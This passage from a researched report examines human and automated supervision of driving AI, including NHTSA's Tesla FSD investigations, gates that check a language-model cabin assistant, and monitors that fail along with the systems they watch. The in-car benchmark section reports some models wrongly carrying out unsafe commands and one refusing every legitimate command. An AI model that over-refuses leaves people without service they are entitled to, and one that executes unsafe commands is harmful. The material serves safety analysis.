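A person who does intervene can also make the wrong choice. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports a case in which the driver overrode the software before a fatal crash. The override does not establish that the software would have avoided the crash, but a safety case that counts every human intervention as a rescue overstates the benefit of human supervision.

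### Investigation PE25012

Uber employed and trained its supervisor, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to supervise its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In October 2025 NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged, covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents reported by the start of the investigation, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

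| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light, or failing to stop for it or detect it properly | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports allege more than one of these failures. Several concern the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem. NHTSA had not yet verified most of the reports, and a failure rate cannot be calculated from them without the distance driven.

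NHTSA wants to know whether some of the system's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" because they come without warning. In at least some red-light cases, the car apparently stopped completely and then set off again. Suppose a car accelerates from a stop at 2 m/s², with crossing traffic 5 m ahead. If the driver brakes firmly after 1.5 seconds, the car stops 2 m short of that traffic, but if the driver takes 2 seconds, the front of the car ends up in the crossing lane.

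Half a second therefore decides the outcome, and the supervisor starts at a disadvantage. Unlike a driver, who already knows whether they intend to go, a supervisor learns what the car will do only when it signals or starts to move. Some complainants said that it gave no warning.

By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the driver's inputs, the alerts and the car's classification of the driver's attention. Those records could distinguish drivers who were not watching from drivers who were watching but could not have intervened.

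Answering a regulator's information request takes a long time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) states that Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand in January and expected to analyse about ten incidents a week after that. NHTSA extended the deadline for several answers to 23 February. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported a series of meetings between the agency and the company. Digital Trends' chronology of NHTSA's actions up to October 2026 shows no closure, upgrade or recall in this case, although a separate investigation into poor visibility advanced to a later stage in March.

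Outsiders can learn little in the meantime. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point to the redactions in federal crash records. A report that one of these systems was engaged does not show whether the driver had time to act. If supervised driving is supposed to give society time to learn, the public needs to see more of the information that the companies and the regulator already have.

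### A camera that supervises the driver

Many manufacturers now monitor the driver with a camera inside the car. Software, usually with a machine-learning component, estimates from the images where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, so one AI system monitors the person who supervises another. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives increasingly strong warnings and may finally withdraw the automation.

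The camera can make the same two kinds of error as any other supervisor. A false alarm is less dangerous than needless braking, but it annoys attentive drivers and gives them a reason to defeat the camera. A missed detection can leave a sleeping driver in charge. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the company's camera-based monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Some owners have reportedly fooled it with plastic doll heads. In July 2026 somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car.

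On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, so the crash is not yet evidence that the monitoring failed.

Even a camera that measures gaze perfectly does not measure attention, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about work. McWilliams and Ward count mind-wandering among the subjects of vigilance research.

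If a camera had triggered a warning once the Tempe operator had looked down for two seconds, the warning would have come four seconds before the impact. If she had again needed three seconds to take control, she would have been ready one second before the impact, but she needed to brake at least two seconds before it to stop in time. A one-second threshold would have given her just enough time, but it would also trigger warnings at many ordinary glances at the mirrors or dashboard.

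Monitoring the operator by camera would have been much more useful earlier in the trip. Someone who looks down for a third of a journey is not supervising, and software could have detected this within minutes and ended the test. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator the whole time, but the NTSB found that the company did not properly use the tools it had to oversee its operators.

Withdrawing the automation creates a problem, because it would hand control to a driver the car has just classified as unfit to take over. A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond to any alarm, so the car needs a fallback manoeuvre that works without a person.

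### Advice from a distance and driving from a distance

A driverless car can still have a human supervisor in an office. In *remote assistance*, the person answers a question or suggests a route while the car keeps steering, braking and watching for obstacles. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes over a data connection. The two methods place very different demands on people and networks.

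Brown describes a Waymo car that requests remote assistance at a construction site with unclear signs. A specialist sees what the sensors record and might tell the car to proceed carefully in the rightmost lane, which it does using its own perception. Brown credits this arrangement for the difference between Waymo's safety record and Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. The comparison is weak, because the two companies also differed in their software, testing and safety management. The crash also developed far too fast for better remote assistance to have changed the outcome.

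Delay matters most in remote driving. Suppose it takes 0.3 seconds in total to send the video to the remote driver and the command back to the car, and the driver needs one second to react. At 50 km/h, the car travels 18 m before it responds to a new hazard, compared with less than 4 m at 10 km/h. The connection may also slow down or fail, so the car must be able to stop by itself. Remote driving is therefore easier to justify for moving a stranded car slowly out of the way than for carrying passengers through traffic.

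Remote assistance tolerates delay better because the car can wait for an answer, as long as waiting is safe. When it isn't, even fast help may come too late, as it did in Cruise's San Francisco crash. Advice can also be wrong, for example when an assistant sees a clear lane on a screen but doesn't know about a cyclist outside the picture. The car should therefore still check every suggestion against its own limits.

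Staffing sets another limit. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each need a minute of help every two hours, eight or nine assistants would be busy on average, and a team of 12 could cope with ordinary variation. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights and 200 cars needed help at once, the same team would take almost 17 minutes to help them all. Remote driving would need one person for every car in motion, which would remove much of the reason for making the fleet driverless. A company can save money by giving each assistant more cars, but it should first show what happens when many cars need help at once.

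### How much time a person needs

Whether a person can supervise depends largely on how much time they have to notice a situation, understand it and act. The boundaries below are approximate, and there is less evidence for them than there should be, given the number of cars on the road.

| Time available | Who could supervise | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about a second | Nobody; software has to act | Resolving a conflict between two braking decisions |
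| A few seconds | A driver who is already watching the road | Braking for a visible pedestrian the car has ignored |
| Longer, after a clear warning | A driver who has looked away | Taking over before the car leaves the area it can handle |
| Minutes, with the car waiting safely | A remote assistant | Choosing a way around a closed lane |
| Days or months | Engineers and regulators | Finding a junction where cars repeatedly run red lights |

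Drivers of Level 2 cars are effective supervisors only for dangers that build up over several seconds in plain sight, and only while they keep watching. A manufacturer can reasonably count on them for those dangers if it monitors their attention and uses realistic figures for how often they miss something. It should not count on them to stop a car that suddenly pulls away from a red light or turns into oncoming traffic. For those errors, the software has to be safe enough without the driver, even if the law and the owner's manual still call the driver responsible.

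## Which part has the last word when many AI functions share a vehicle

The designs described so far mostly pair one driving model with one supervisor. A new car may contain several other learned functions, and even one meant for cabin comfort can contribute to a crash. On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car hit a guardrail on a Chinese highway after its voice system turned off the headlights, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The driver had asked it to turn off the reading lights. Global Times reports that, according to the owner, attempts to switch the headlights back on failed. The Drive's *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* cites a dashcam video of the crash and an acknowledgement from the manufacturer. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car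 Crashed* calls the link between the glitch and the crash alleged.

The driver's request was harmless. It became dangerous because the voice system could also switch off the headlights of a moving car.

### What each function can affect

| Function | What it does | What it can physically affect |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detects road users, lanes and signs | Nothing directly, but the car may not brake for a pedestrian it misses |
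| Path planning | Chooses the path and speed | Steering, brakes and drive motor |
| Driver monitoring | Estimates whether the driver is watching the road | Warnings, seat vibration and, in some cars, whether the automation stays on |
| Cabin assistant | Turns speech into requests | Climate, windows, lights and door locks, and in some designs the driving mode or speed |
| Motor control | Turns a torque command into electric current | The force at the driven wheels |

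The outputs of these functions can conflict. For example, if the driver falls asleep, driver monitoring may request a stop while the path planner is accelerating to merge. Engineers can settle such conflicts in three ways.

One option is to give a central AI coordinator information from every function and let it command them all. It can combine signs that no single function detects together, such as a drooping head and an abnormal pulse. But its mistakes can also affect every function.

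Another option is to keep the functions separate and send their requests through a fixed arbitrator, which is conventional code that applies stated priorities. Engineers can review and test this code thoroughly, but they have to anticipate the conflicts between requests.

Engineers can also protect each function locally. A door latch could stay locked above walking pace, whichever program sends the command to open it. A local check like this works even when the higher-level software fails, but it has little information about the rest of the car. Driver monitoring, for example, could follow its own rules correctly and still switch off the automation during a swerve.

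A car can combine all three. The important question is which part can overrule the others.

### What companies propose

Several companies are moving towards central coordination. The evidence is mainly their own accounts of what they are building or selling, which include no independent safety tests.

In January 2026 Geely (2026), the Chinese carmaker that owns the Lynk & Co brand, announced a "super AI brain" that coordinates cockpit, chassis, safety and driving functions. ChinaEVHome's *Geely Unveils Full-Domain AI 2.0, Plans 10 New Models for 2026* (2026) describes an agent called Eva as the "global commander" above more specialised agents. An agent here is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions. Gasgoo's *CES 2026* reports that the "decision brain" is a language model that also processes other kinds of data. In its announcement, Geely doesn't explain what happens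 if this brain conflicts with a safety function. None of these accounts links the new system to the car in the February crash.

The chip company Qualcomm offers carmakers a set of vehicle agents, which its *From software-defined to AI-defined* describes as software that can "orchestrate and personalize vehicle functions in real time". In *How Snapdragon Chassis Agents Bring Agentic AI to the AI-Defined Vehicle*, Girish Shirasat, a senior director at the company, explains that agents reach the car's functions through a separate software interface for each area, such as driver assistance or the cockpit. In one of his examples, the car responds to a bumpy road by switching to comfort mode and adjusting its speed. In another, it adjusts cruise control in response to a tyre pressure problem. Shirasat describes software that isolates safety-critical programs from others on the same chip, but he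 doesn't describe any check of whether the car is in a suitable state for a requested action, or any rule for conflicting requests.

*Building an on-device multimodal assistant for automobiles* (Ang, 2025) describes a smaller system that the chip designer Arm demonstrated. A "supervisor agent" routes each request to a specialised agent, such as one that controls cabin settings. Despite its name, the supervisor agent does not check the requests. A separate guardrail checks what the user said against written rules before the supervisor agent receives it. Each agent can use only the tools it needs, which limits the damage from a wrong choice.

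Ang built the prototype during an internship, on a cloud server with mock vehicle data. Pairing a phone took just under five seconds, not counting the Bluetooth connection. A car at 120 km/h travels up to 167 m in that time, so a system this slow could not settle a braking conflict. Arm's internal comparison favoured separate agents under a dispatcher over one large agent, because they gave more consistent results as the system grew. This supports dividing the work among agents, but it doesn't show that the dispatcher should control anything dangerous.

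### Freedom from interference

Manufacturers increasingly run several functions on one computer, some with an ASIL and some rated only QM. According to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that standardises vehicle software, engineers following ISO 26262 must then either develop all the software on the computer to the highest ASIL present or show that lower-rated software cannot disturb higher-rated software. The standard calls the second condition freedom from interference. A cabin assistant could disturb a brake program on the same computer in three ways.

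- **Memory.** A programming error in the assistant could overwrite the value that holds the requested braking force. Engineers prevent this by putting the two programs in separate memory partitions, so that code in one cannot change data in the other.
- **Timing.** The assistant could occupy the processor and delay the brake program by 0.2 seconds, or almost 7 m at 120 km/h. The operating system can limit each program's processor time, and a watchdog can check that the brake program runs as often as it should. AUTOSAR warns that one such check, which times the interval between two points in a program, misses a program that never reaches the second point.
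- **Communication.** A braking message could arrive late, twice or altered, or come from the wrong sender. Counters and checksums in each message help the receiver detect this.

These measures are well established on simpler vehicle computers, but large AI models need more powerful ones. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* reports in its 2025 abstract significant challenges in achieving the same separation on AUTOSAR's platform for these more powerful computers.

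Even perfect separation would not have kept the headlights on in the Lynk & Co case. A request to turn them off can arrive on time, unaltered and from the expected sender, and still be dangerous. AUTOSAR's lists of faults do not include a correctly delivered request that the car should not carry out.

An assistant rated QM becomes a safety matter as soon as it can request an action that could hurt somebody. For example, engineers might rate the sudden loss of headlights on a dark motorway S3 for severity, E3 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives ASIL B. Developing the whole assistant to ASIL B would be extremely difficult because it is a language model. It is much easier to develop a small gate to ASIL B and place it between the assistant and the headlights.

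### Opening a door at 110 km/h

A child in the back of a car travelling at 110 km/h says, "Open the door." With a gate in place, the request could pass through these steps.

1. Speech recognition turns the words into text.
2. The assistant selects the function that opens the rear door and sends a request.
3. The gate reads the car's speed from the wheel sensors and the selected gear from the transmission. It doesn't use the assistant's description of the situation.
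4. Its rule allows the door to open only if the car is stationary and in park. The gate rejects the request, and the latch receives no command.
5. The gate returns the reason, and the assistant tells the child that the door can't open while the car is moving.

If the speed signal is missing, the gate should also block the command. This could trap people after a crash that damages the sensors, so the door needs a mechanical release that works without the gate.

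The gate has to come after the assistant has chosen an action. A guardrail that screens only what the driver says, like the one in Arm's prototype, would have passed the request to turn off the reading lights because nothing in it was unsafe. The gate also has to sit close to the function it protects. If the only protection is a touchscreen that hides the door button while the car is moving, a voice assistant that calls the same function by another route will bypass it.

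After the crash, Lynk & Co adopted a rule of this kind through a software update. The company said that headlights "can only be turned off manually while the vehicle is in motion". The rule works even if the voice system makes the same mistake again. InsideEVs reports that owners tested other brands and found that some might have similar weaknesses.

Changes of driving mode need a more detailed rule because some are harmless at speed. The gate might allow softer suspension but block turning off stability control on a motorway. It might delay a sharper accelerator response until the driver releases the pedal, because the car could otherwise surge forward. When a comfort-mode change also affects speed, as in Qualcomm's example, the gate could limit how quickly the car slows down.

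### Whether the assistant could be its own gate

A language model could in principle decide for itself which requests are safe. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 202 written scenarios. Each gave the model a command, the speaker's role, the state of the car and the available functions. The model had to choose one of seven responses, such as carrying out the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation or leaving the action to the driver. In 161 scenarios, the correct response was something other than carrying out the command.

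| Model | Matched the reference decision | Wrongly carried out (of 161) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 |
| Gemini Flash | 88.1% | 2 |

The two weakest models were the ones small enough to run on a modest local computer. An assistant can look safe because it refuses too many commands to be useful. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer dangerous errors than the larger Llama model partly because it refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. When Afroze and colleagues gave it only general safety advice, it made no dangerous errors but refused all 41.

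Two or three errors in 161 are still too many for a model acting alone. If a million cars each received one such command a week, an assistant that wrongly carried out 1.2% of them would do so 12,000 times a week. Real drivers may give fewer difficult commands than the test did, but the test also assumed perfect speech recognition. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) had people speak 30 commands aloud to a system using each of four models. But it scored the models by their agreement with simple keyword rules, which doesn't show that their choices were safe.

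Repeated requests are a further problem. If a model correctly refuses to open the door 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a child who asks ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas a fixed gate produces the same result every time. *TRACE* (2026) measures such inconsistency on CAR-bench, a simulated in-car assistant test with 58 tools and 19 rules, by counting how often a model succeeds in every one of several runs.

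Afroze and colleagues conclude that cars need an independent layer that checks permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) applies a similar principle in an assistant built for CAR-bench: "A student LLM proposes; a deterministic teacher disposes." The language model is still useful for working out what people mean, but conventional code determines what the car may do.

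### When steering and braking compete for grip

A door gate can judge one request at a time. Steering and braking are harder to separate because both depend on the same tyres. In a simplified model, the car's braking and sideways acceleration must satisfy:

(braking)² + (sideways acceleration)² ≤ (grip limit)²

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h towards a stationary vehicle that blocks its lane. The road is wet, and the car's tyres can provide at most 6 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. One function requests braking at 5 m/s², and another requests 5 m/s² sideways to steer around the vehicle. Each request is within the limit, but together they require about 7.1 m/s², so the tyres will slide if the car attempts both in full.

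The table shows three ways to divide the available grip. The last column gives the distance the car needs to move 2 m sideways, ignoring any delay.

| Rule | Braking | Sideways acceleration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering has priority | 3.3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 21 m |
| Reduce both equally | 4.2 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² | 22 m |
| Braking has priority | 5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 24 m |

If the obstacle is 23 m ahead, the car clears it when steering has priority but hits it when braking does. Even if the car braked in a straight line with all the available grip, it would still hit the obstacle at about 67 km/h. If the obstacle is 70 m ahead, the requested braking stops the car in about 63 m, so it doesn't need to swerve. A rule that always favours steering could then needlessly send the car into oncoming traffic.

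A fixed order of priority therefore cannot settle this conflict safely in every case. The arbitrator would have to determine how far away the obstacle is and whether the next lane is clear, which requires much of the same analysis as planning the path. It is safer to have one planner choose steering and braking together, and to have fixed code check that the combination stays within the grip limit. This is harder when a separate supplier provides the emergency braking. The brakes in Uber's test car had no rule for choosing between competing commands, which was one reason Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

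The grip limit is also only an estimate. If the road allows 4 m/s² instead of 6, a plan that passed the check can still make the tyres slide. Anti-lock brakes and stability control react to actual wheel slip and the car's rotation, so they help the driver or the automation keep control, but they cannot determine whether swerving was the right decision.

### Protection beside a learned motor controller

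Learned components are also appearing in functions that passengers never notice. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a motor controller from the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. An electric motor's controller needs the position of the rotor, the part that turns, to time the current correctly. A sensor usually measures this position, but here a neural network estimates it from currents and voltages at higher speeds, which saves the cost and space of the sensor. The rest of the controller is conventional.

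Scholz and colleagues first worked out how much error the motor can tolerate. They simulated position errors, measured how far these changed the motor's speed and set a cautious limit of 3 degrees. They then disturbed the network's inputs, for example by adding noise or briefly removing a signal. For most of these disturbances, more than 95% of the position estimates stayed within the limit. A constant offset in the current or voltage readings, which a drifting sensor might produce, could cause larger errors.

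Scholz and colleagues also tested four detectors meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data, and none was reliable against every disturbance. With the largest offset, the best detector flagged about 65% of the inputs and the worst about 5%. They recommend combining such detectors with other checks at three levels. The component checks its own inputs, the surrounding system compares the component's output with expected behaviour and can switch to a backup, and the vehicle can move to a safer mode.

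A simple check of this kind compares the change in the network's estimate of the rotor's angle with how far the rotor can physically turn. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, a rotor turns 3.6 degrees in a tenth of a millisecond. If the estimate jumps by 40 degrees in that time, conventional code can reject it without knowing why the network was wrong. A central AI coordinator that took half a second to respond would be far too slow for this, since the rotor would turn 50 times before it answered.

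The experiments used a small test motor with loads of a few thousandths of a newton metre, whereas a car's drive motor can deliver hundreds of newton metres. The method could still carry over to cars, although the numbers may not. It is limited, however, because a motor controller can deliver exactly the requested torque while the car accelerates towards a pedestrian. Only a function with information about the road can prevent that.

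### A language model as the central supervisor

Katzourakis (2025), in *Systems Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether a language model could supervise the driving itself. In his simulation, a car starts at 36 km/h and two pedestrians cross the road ahead without looking. Conventional code describes the situation in words, including each pedestrian's distance and whether they will have crossed in time. Google's Gemini model then picks one of seven written rules and returns a fixed response, such as braking at 2 m/s² and moving slightly to one side.

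The car avoided both pedestrians when the program consulted the model every half second of simulated time, but overlapped with one when it consulted the model every two seconds. This is unsurprising, since a car travels 20 m in two seconds at the starting speed. The result doesn't show that the model can answer within half a second on a real road, because the simulated car waited while the program paused for four seconds between requests to stay within a free usage limit.

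The published log contains a conflict that an arbitrator would have to settle. At one point the program queried the language model about each pedestrian separately. The model's answer was to brake and move aside for the first, but to accelerate and return to the centre for the second, who was not in the road. The car slowed at the next step, so the program must have acted on the braking answer, but the language model did not choose between the two. Katzourakis also found that an earlier wording of the rules led to a response he considered wrong, and he advises caution before drawing firm conclusions.

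The experiment is useful early evidence that a language model can select from a short list of driving actions. But it covers only one scenario, and conventional code did the difficult work of interpreting that scenario. The simulated car's steering and braking also did not share a grip limit, so the experiment could not have revealed the conflict on the wet road.

A central model is easier to justify for requests that can wait and need information from several functions. If a driver shows signs of a medical emergency, the model could request an emergency call, hazard lights and a gradual stop. The arbitrator and the local protections would still determine whether the car may slow down and how hard it may brake. If the model failed, the car would lose some coordination but keep its brakes, door gate and motor checks.

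Manufacturers would have to maintain this separation as they add features. Ang points out that new tools can plug into Arm's assistant without changes to the dispatcher's core code, which is convenient for developers but easy to get wrong. The gate should refuse any function that engineers haven't yet written a rule for, because an update that adds an ability could otherwise let the assistant cause a crash in a new way.

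## Whether a supervisor fails at the same moments as the system it checks

Gates, fixed limits and learned supervisors protect a car only if they still work when the function they check fails. Suppose one program looks for pedestrians in a camera's images, and a second program checks it using the same images. On a clear day, the second may detect someone the first missed. If low sun turns the image white, neither will detect anyone. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables both the function and its check.

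### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Under ISO 26262, engineers may split a strict safety requirement between two channels, a method called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original level. Engineers label the parts B(D) or QM(D), for example, as a reminder that together they must still satisfy an ASIL D requirement.

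The split can save a great deal of work. A manufacturer could build two braking channels to ASIL B, each able to prevent the collision alone. Or it could develop the driving model under ordinary quality management and build a small protection layer to ASIL D. Supporters of fixed protection favour the second arrangement because the driving model, which nobody can verify, then carries no ASIL.

Both arrangements require the channels to be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one channel spreads to the other. If they find a plausible dependence and cannot control it, the split is invalid and both channels have to meet ASIL D. Running a copy of the same program on a second computer is not enough, because both copies contain the same errors.

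A shared input can also defeat the purpose of the split. A following-distance check needs the distance to the car ahead. If it gets that distance from the driving model's perception software, that software becomes part of the ASIL D channel, and the manufacturer must develop a large neural network to the strictest level, which the split was supposed to avoid.

ASIL decomposition also deals only with malfunctions, and a working camera that misses a pedestrian because of glare has not malfunctioned. A manufacturer could therefore carry out the decomposition correctly and still sell a car in which both channels miss the pedestrian at the same time.

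### What a small overlap does to the failure rate

In an invented example, a driving model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its supervisor misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the two fail independently, an uncaught failure occurs once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that 5% of the driving model's failures have a cause that also blinds the supervisor. The rate of uncaught failures becomes:

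rate = F × [c + (1 − c) × m]

F is the rate at which the driving model fails, c is the share of those failures that also prevent the supervisor from detecting them, and m is the share of the remaining failures that the supervisor misses. These figures give about 5 uncaught failures per million hours, roughly fifty times as many as before. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would have about 1,500 uncaught failures a year instead of 30.

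Making the supervisor better at catching the other failures hardly helps. Even if it missed only one in a million of them, the total number of uncaught failures would fall by less than 2%. The manufacturer has to reduce the overlap instead. In this example, even an overlap of 0.1% would add as much to the total as the supervisor's misses among the other failures do now.

It would be very hard to show that the overlap is that small. Engineers would need about 3,000 dangerous failures, none of which blinded the supervisor, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such failures would blind it. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving, or about a year for 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day. An update to either system could make the result outdated. Simulation can produce failures much faster, but only from causes the engineers have thought to simulate.

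Ranjbar and colleagues associate ASIL D with one failure in 100 million hours. The standard applies rates like this to random hardware faults, such as a broken chip, so it is not a formal limit for a driving model's mistakes. As a comparison, though, it is ten times stricter than the result above for independent failures and about 500 times stricter than the result with a 5% overlap.

Two systems can also fail together even if they share no parts, because some situations are hard for both. The next example, also invented, assumes that in any given kind of weather, the two systems miss pedestrians independently of each other.

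| Conditions | Share of encounters | Each system misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Low sun | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| All conditions | 100% | About 1 in 910 | About 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer who knew only that each system misses 1 pedestrian in 910 overall, and assumed the misses were independent, would expect both to miss the same pedestrian about once in 830,000. The true rate is about 80 times higher, and almost all the joint misses happen in low sun. Engineers therefore need to measure the two systems together in each difficult condition, because multiplying their average miss rates can be badly misleading.

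### Needless interventions

A supervisor that checks the driving model ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car brakes needlessly about every 28 hours. For somebody who drives an hour a day, that is roughly once a month. In the 10,000 hours it takes the driving model to make one dangerous mistake, the supervisor would intervene needlessly about 360 times. Reducing that to one needless intervention would require a false alarm rate of one in 360 million checks.

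Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the supervisor wait for three alarms in a row before it acts. But the errors are not independent, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one image will probably look like one in the next. Waiting therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were random and three in a row almost never occurred. The two extra checks also take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels almost 7 m.

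### Where shared failures come from

When a supervisor and the system it checks fail together, a shared sensor is the easiest cause to find. A second camera helps if the first one breaks, but if both sit behind the same windscreen, glare and dirt can impair both at once.

Two networks with different designs can still fail at the same moments if they learn from the same training data. If the recordings contain nobody on a skateboard, both networks may ignore people on skateboards. If the people labelling the recordings are told to mark only fully visible pedestrians, both networks may also learn to ignore someone half hidden by a parked van. Testing would not reveal this problem if the same people had labelled the test images, because neither network would appear to have made a mistake.

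The two systems may also share a processor, a power supply or a software library, so that one fault stops both. Separate computers prevent much of this, but they cost more, take up more space and use more electricity.

A shared development team, or even just shared requirements, is harder to remove. The design of Uber's test car in Tempe did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A second team working from the same requirements might well have left out those pedestrians too, even with its own sensors, data and computers.

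A common cause can even prevent a company from learning about a failure. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office warns that Tesla's crash data may undercount some of the most serious incidents, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data from the car. Tesla's automated reporting then receives nothing, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation-detection software

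An unfinished US investigation shows how hard it can be to establish whether a monitor fails along with the system it monitors. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system and relying on cameras alone. It also added software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which calls this software the degradation detection system.

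On 28 November 2023 a Tesla with FSD engaged was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation software the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, based on four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury.

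NHTSA upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead the agency to seek a recall. NHTSA estimates that this stage covers 3,203,754 vehicles, compared with 2,410,002 in the first. Its opening summary lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

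These findings fit a common-cause failure, because the conditions that hid the vehicle ahead may also have made the software fail to warn the driver. However, a monitor that uses the same cameras need not fail at the same moment. It can easily recognise a completely white image as useless, but thin dust is harder to detect because the picture may still look like an ordinary empty road after the car ahead has faded from it.

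The driver is supposed to catch what both the system and its supervisor miss, but low sun can dazzle a person as well as a camera. A driver who gets no warning also has less reason to expect trouble. NHTSA wrote in a letter to Tesla on 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*) that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

NHTSA also asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. If a car enters a dust cloud at 110 km/h, and the software needs one second to recognise the dust and the driver another three to take over, the car travels about 122 m before the driver has control. By then it would have hit a lorry stopped 100 m inside the cloud.

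Tesla's updates offer limited reassurance so far. By the company's own analysis, the update it began in June 2024 might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In 2024 Tesla also changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, which makes false alerts less annoying but real ones easier to miss. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change.

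Tesla said in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", prevents glare from degrading camera performance. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only glare, and image processing cannot recover light that fog or dust has blocked before it reaches the camera.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train and test two monitors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which both appear to be learned. It also requests their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. NHTSA further asks about changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the software to miss more real problems. The requested figures would show how well the monitors work on average. To measure how much their failures overlap with FSD's, NHTSA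 would also need to know how often they gave a timely warning when FSD had failed to detect something.

In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for emails, test records and reports related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. The title suggests that radar helped in some situations, but the letter does not describe the document's contents.

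Tesla had until 12 August to respond. Electrek (2026) notes that the company risked a fine of up to $27,874 a day if it did not answer fully. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on the crashes, needless braking and "Radar Saves Us". In October 2026, Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way.

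Nobody can yet calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify all relevant crashes because of limitations in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The calculation would also require the distance driven in each driving mode, and NHTSA has requested monthly figures.

### What runtime monitors have caught in tests

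Researchers can measure a monitor's misses more directly in simulation, because they know where every pedestrian is. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor called FAME, which watches for errors that a perception system does not report itself. FAME does not analyse the neural network. Engineers write rules about how its output should behave over time, and a program turns the rules into monitoring code. One of the rules reads:

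G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1] (confidence > 0.8))

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever the system classifies an object less than 30 m away as a pedestrian, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

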